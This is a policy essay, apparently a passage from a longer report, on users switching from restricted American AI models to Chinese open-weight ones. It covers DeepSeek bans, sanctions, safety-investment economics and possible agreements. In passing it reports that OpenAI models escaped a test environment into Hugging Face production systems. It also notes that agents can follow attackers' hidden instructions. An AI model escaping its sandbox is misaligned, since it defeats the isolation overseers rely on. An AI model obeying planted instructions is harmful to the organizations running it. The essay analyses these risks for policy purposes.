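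A recent case supports CNAS's argument. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on 20 November. It says an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees conclude that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month lag in cybersecurity. Five months isn't much shorter than six, but a model five months behind now has capabilities that an American company withheld from the public.

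The absolute standard is the better measure of risk for deciding how urgently banks and hospitals should fix their software. The gap matters more for deciding whether to keep an American safeguard, because attackers would still have the Chinese model if the safeguard were removed, and would gain a second option, possibly a better one. According to the earlier break-even calculation, the safeguard reduces total harm as long as the foreign model is less harmful than the American one would be without the safeguard.

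### Whether to restrict Chinese models too

If users can avoid American safeguards by switching to a Chinese model, one response is to restrict the Chinese model too. The House committees make the fullest case for acting. They began their investigation in April 2026 and collected documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

The committees compare Chinese AI to telecom equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The committees expect AI models to be even harder to remove, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They also warn that models that are cheap now could become more expensive, because some Chinese licenses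 now require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

The committees cite attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This is good evidence that criminals misuse open-weight models, but weaker evidence for restricting what American companies use, because such a rule wouldn't bind the attacker.

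Experts quoted in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026) say restrictions would also make AI more expensive and slow innovation without stopping the global spread of Chinese models. The article appeared in *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, but the price gap described earlier makes at least their claim about higher prices plausible.

A restriction makes more sense as protection for the organization that uses the model. An agent that easily follows an attacker's hidden instructions endangers the agency that runs it, regardless of which models criminals use. CNAS also recommends a milder measure, according to The Washington Times (2026), in which the government would publish risk assessments of advanced Chinese models and more detailed security alerts. Companies could then decide which tasks are safe to give those models.

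### The bans so far

Most of the rules adopted so far single out DeepSeek, and they apply either to its app or to government use.

| Authority | Date | What the rule covers | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority | January 2025 | DeepSeek's handling of Italian users' data | Weights that people run themselves |
| South Korea's privacy regulator | February to April 2025 | New downloads of the app | The website, existing users and the weights |
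| Virginia | February 2025 | State devices and networks | Private use elsewhere |
| US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | Order dated July 2026, published in October | Federal civilian agencies | National security systems and most private use |

Italy's regulator acted after DeepSeek claimed that European law didn't apply to it, and the app disappeared from the Italian Apple and Google stores. South Korea's regulator objected to the transfer of users' data abroad and allowed downloads again after DeepSeek changed its privacy practices. Both cases were about personal data, as was Italy's earlier ban on ChatGPT.

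American states acted at about the same time. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes action by the governors of Texas, New York and Virginia, and bills in Georgia and Kansas that would also have covered other Chinese models. Virginia's order cites DeepSeek's failure to block harmful prompts as well as data access by the Chinese government, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*.

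The DHS order goes further. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they have, though they can request exceptions. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", so an agency can't avoid it by buying an American product built on DeepSeek. Woollacott's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that DHS cited data protection and the risk of malware.

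The order may also affect private companies that work for the government. It is based on a 2018 supply-chain security law that intelligence officials had already used against the Swiss company Acronis. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* explains that contractors may not supply or use a prohibited product on a federal contract covered by such an order, and that they must keep checking for new orders. A software company might therefore have to stop using a DeepSeek-based coding tool on work for an agency, but could still use it for other customers.

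But the order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates. A contractor could comply by replacing DeepSeek with Qwen or Kimi, which would not reduce the use of Chinese models. The No Adversarial AI Act would close this gap. As introduced by members of Congress from both parties in June 2025, the bill would create a list of AI systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and bar federal agencies from using them, with exceptions for purposes such as research and testing. A Senate bill, S. 765, is much narrower. It covers DeepSeek's app and any successor app or service from High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. That wording doesn't clearly cover DeepSeek's weights when an American company hosts them.

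### The threat of sanctions

The Commerce Department could also add Chinese developers to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. By June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Officials returned to the idea of limiting Chinese models after Kimi K3 came out in July. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that they were considering procurement limits, security warnings and regulatory pressure instead of an outright ban.

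The same article says that listing a developer would effectively block Americans from accessing its technology without a license. Z.ai's experience suggests otherwise. The Commerce Department put the company, then known as Zhipu, on the list in January 2025. Seventeen months later, its GLM-5.2 became one of the most popular open-weight models on American platforms, and Hugging Face used it to investigate its break-in. The list limits what Americans can send to a company, and downloading published weights sends it nothing. A listing could still discourage cautious firms, or stop them from paying for a developer's own service.

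Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of mid-October, Washington had not listed DeepSeek over its alleged copying of American models. In late November, the House committees were still recommending that Congress set "durable rules" and find out which Chinese models American organizations were running. So at the start of December 2026, the United States restricted Chinese models mainly in government, and most private companies could still use them.

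The US government and American developers are also trying to slow the development of future Chinese models. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes pressure on Chinese companies' access to chips and to the outputs of American models. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely. Anthropic has made it harder to extract Claude's reasoning to train other models. If these measures work, they could reduce future leakage by making the alternatives less attractive, but they won't affect models that are already public.

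### What happened to use after the bans

There is little good evidence on how much these bans reduced the use of Chinese models, and simple before-and-after comparisons can mislead. In South Korea, the app-tracking company IGAWorks counted about 190,000 daily DeepSeek users on 28 January 2025 and about 75,000 on 4 February, a fall of roughly 60 percent. The regulator didn't suspend downloads until 15 February, so comparing late January with March would make the suspension look responsible for a decline that began earlier, when the novelty wore off. Microsoft later found that few Koreans used DeepSeek, even though the app had returned in April 2025, so the suspension probably isn't the main reason for DeepSeek's low share there.

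Experts cited in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expected the DHS order to influence software firms and cloud providers as well as agencies. OpenRouter's totals for the autumn show no obvious sign of this, but they include customers worldwide, so they could easily hide a decline among American companies.

Ramp could run a better test, because it can see which of its customers pay for platforms that offer Chinese models. It could compare federal contractors with similar companies that don't sell to the government, before and after the order. The baseline should end before 24 July, the date on the order, because some agencies may have acted before the order was published on 20 October. The comparison should also cover every Chinese developer. Otherwise, a switch from DeepSeek to Qwen would look like a success.

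### Why weights are harder to ban than an app

An app depends on companies that a government can identify. Apple and Google control the app stores, internet providers can block the address, and the developer runs the servers, which users still need even if they get around a block with a VPN. The developer also has a reason to comply if it wants to return to the market, as DeepSeek did in South Korea.

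A downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 works on a company's own server without an app store or a connection to Z.ai. If the government ordered Hugging Face to delete the model, people could still get it from foreign sites or from each other. Uko (2026) reports in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that a complete ban could be nearly impossible to enforce for this reason.

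A ban on weights could still have some effect, since large American hosts such as AWS would probably remove the models and public companies would stop using them openly. It would be hardest to enforce against products whose makers don't know, or don't disclose, which model they started from. The DHS order covers such products, but an agency can only remove those it can identify. A duty to disclose the base model would help honest suppliers comply, though it wouldn't reveal a model that a supplier hides.

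A ban would therefore work better on law-abiding companies than on attackers. That may be acceptable if the goal is to protect government data, but it is a serious weakness if the goal is to stop people from using AI to attack others.

### Would free alternatives make providers spend less on safety?

Open-weight models could weaken safety even if nobody switched to them. Customers who can threaten to leave for a free model can bargain for lower fees, and a provider that earns less might spend less on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows that safety spending doesn't have to fall.

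In Tsoy's model, one provider sells AI to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider chooses how much safety training to do and then bargains with each company over the fee. Each company decides how much training to add, and the companies compete for customers. A company's cost for each unit it produces is:

**c = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β**

- n is the amount of safety training data the provider uses, and k is the amount the company adds.
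- ρ is between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data are less useful to a company than its own.
- b measures how much accidents cost, and β measures how quickly more data reduces them.
- a is the cost that would remain even with a perfectly trained model.

Accidents here are things like a chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice. The companies that deploy the chatbot pay for these accidents, so they will pay more for a safer model. That gives the model's provider a reason to invest in safety even if it isn't liable for the accidents.

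When the two sides bargain, the provider gets a share φ of what the company gains by choosing its model over the best alternative. In simplified form, with *m* companies:

**Provider's profit = m × φ × [G(n) − R] − C(n)**

G(n) is what each company gains from the provider's model, R is what it would gain from the best alternative, and C(n) is what the provider spends on safety. A good open-weight model raises R, which lowers the provider's profit. But R doesn't depend on n, so a higher R lowers profit by the same amount at every level of safety spending, and the most profitable level stays the same.

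Suppose ten companies split the gains equally with the provider. Extra safety training costs the provider $3 million and raises each company's gain from $5 million to $6 million.

| Each company's gain from the best alternative | Profit without the extra training | Profit with it |
|---|---|---|
| $0 (no alternative) | $25 million | $27 million |
| $4 million | $5 million | $7 million |
| $5.5 million | $0 (the companies leave) | −$0.5 million |

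In the first two rows, the training adds $2 million to profit whether or not the companies have an alternative. In the last row, the alternative is so good that the provider can't make money with or without the training, so the provider leaves the market. Tsoy's result therefore holds only while the provider's model is profitable.

The result also assumes that more safety training never makes the model less useful. This is reasonable for training that stops a chatbot from inventing refund policies, but it doesn't fit Fable 5's launch filters, which blocked legitimate biology work. Such a filter reduces G for a biologist, and a good open-weight model then makes leaving more attractive. Tsoy's model therefore doesn't show that providers will keep filters that drive customers away.

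Tsoy's analysis also doesn't cover the most serious risks. It explicitly leaves out catastrophic ones. In its main model, companies pay for their own accidents, but an AI company's customers don't normally pay when a stranger uses the same AI model to attack a hospital. The analysis also treats the alternative as fixed, but Chinese developers may improve their models by training on the outputs of American ones.

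In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards don't reduce total safety investment, but strict ones can push a provider out of the market. Free alternatives make that more likely. In the example, a free alternative worth $4 million cuts the provider's best profit from $27 million to $7 million. If a rule cost the provider another $10 million and gave customers nothing they would pay for, the provider could afford it without the free alternative but not with it.

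### Narrow filters, verified access and notice

A narrower filter blocks fewer legitimate requests, so fewer people have a reason to leave. Anthropic's August update to its biology filter shows how much a filter can improve. The people still blocked may be more determined, so the leakage rate could rise even as fewer requests move to foreign models. Suppose a broad filter blocks 500 requests and 10 percent of them go to a foreign model, while a narrower one blocks 75 and 40 percent go. The leakage rate is four times as high, but only 30 requests move instead of 50. The narrower filter is better if it still catches the dangerous requests, which a provider has to test separately.

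Verified access would be most useful if providers approved hospitals, banks and security teams before an emergency. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski similarly recommend that countries negotiate guarantees of access to American models. Allied governments and businesses had no contractual remedy when they lost access to Fable 5. A guarantee could reduce their reason to switch to Chinese models, but nobody has measured by how much.

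Giving notice before a withdrawal lets companies test a replacement, so less software breaks. But notice may not reduce leakage, because in Kim's study, developers who moved before a model's retirement were no less likely to change provider than those who moved after. Notice also gives attackers time to use a dangerous model before it disappears. If a government can't give notice for that reason, it can at least leave a reasonable substitute available, as the June order did with Opus 4.8.

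### Duties on hosts and deployers

A rule that applies to whoever hosts or deploys a model can reduce leakage without banning anything. If both Claude and a hosted copy of GLM-5.2 have to screen for the same dangerous requests, a user can't escape the screening by switching between them. Britain's age checks show that such rules can reach foreign services. The main gap is private use, because when someone runs a model on their own computer, there is no outside host to screen their requests.

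Companies that build products on a model are easier to reach. Gomes points to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which makes companies liable for defective software even if they weren't at fault. The directive exempts free software supplied outside a business but covers a commercial product built on an open-weight model. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, so there is no evidence yet on whether it affects which models companies choose.

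In Tsoy's model, a company that uses a closed AI model can rely partly on the provider's safety training. If the company switches to open weights, it loses that contribution and generally ends up with less safety training in total. A rule that sets a minimum level of safety for the finished product would make the company fill that gap itself, which removes some of the savings from switching. In the same model, moving existing liability from the company to the provider would not change safety investment, because the provider would charge higher fees to cover the liability.

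Duties on deployers would also cover risks unrelated to foreign models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face's production systems. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the decision to run them with reduced safeguards in a poorly isolated environment. A filter on the public version of a model would not have prevented the escape.

### American open-weight models

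Better American open-weight models would give users who leave a closed model an alternative to foreign ones. The House committees found that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want, and the first heading in their recommendations is "Build the American Alternative." Earlier download counts suggest there is demand for American open-weight models, since OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B was very popular for its size.

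Subsidizing American open-weight models would reduce dependence on China, but it wouldn't restore the safeguard, because American developers can't control downloaded copies either. Governments therefore need to decide whether they are trying to keep customers with American developers or to keep dangerous uses where someone can monitor them. Subsidies help with the first goal and could make the second harder.

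Governments could fund safety work as well as capability. In Tsoy's model, a subsidy for safety training increases investment without cutting profits, unlike a fine or an audit. The money could go to misuse tests before a release, or to research on safeguards that are harder to remove.

### International agreement

An agreement with China could bring Chinese developers under the same rules as American ones. Gomes proposes an institution modeled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. AI chips would keep signed records of large training runs and report regularly to the authority that licenses them. Unusual patterns or missing reports would trigger closer inspection. The most capable models could run only on registered installations, which seems hard to combine with letting anyone download their weights.

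Chips are easier to inspect than files, but the proposal has gaps. Removing a model's safeguards can take minutes, which would be far below the threshold for a large training run. Chips without the new mechanisms would also stay in use for years. Gomes warns that governments could abuse the controls to monitor legitimate research or shut down computing they dislike, and wants several parties to approve any enforcement action for that reason.

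A full inspection system also looks politically unlikely while the US and Chinese governments are fighting over chips and copied models. After DHS published its order against DeepSeek, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of ignoring a consensus between the two countries' leaders and promised to protect Chinese companies.

A more modest agreement could focus on the period before a developer publishes its weights. Z.ai and DeepSeek already treat publication as a separate decision from launching a service. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American testing institutes published their joint assessment of its hacking skills on 23 July, so outside experts can evidently produce useful results in that time. An agreement would need to specify which results should delay publication and who could enforce the delay.
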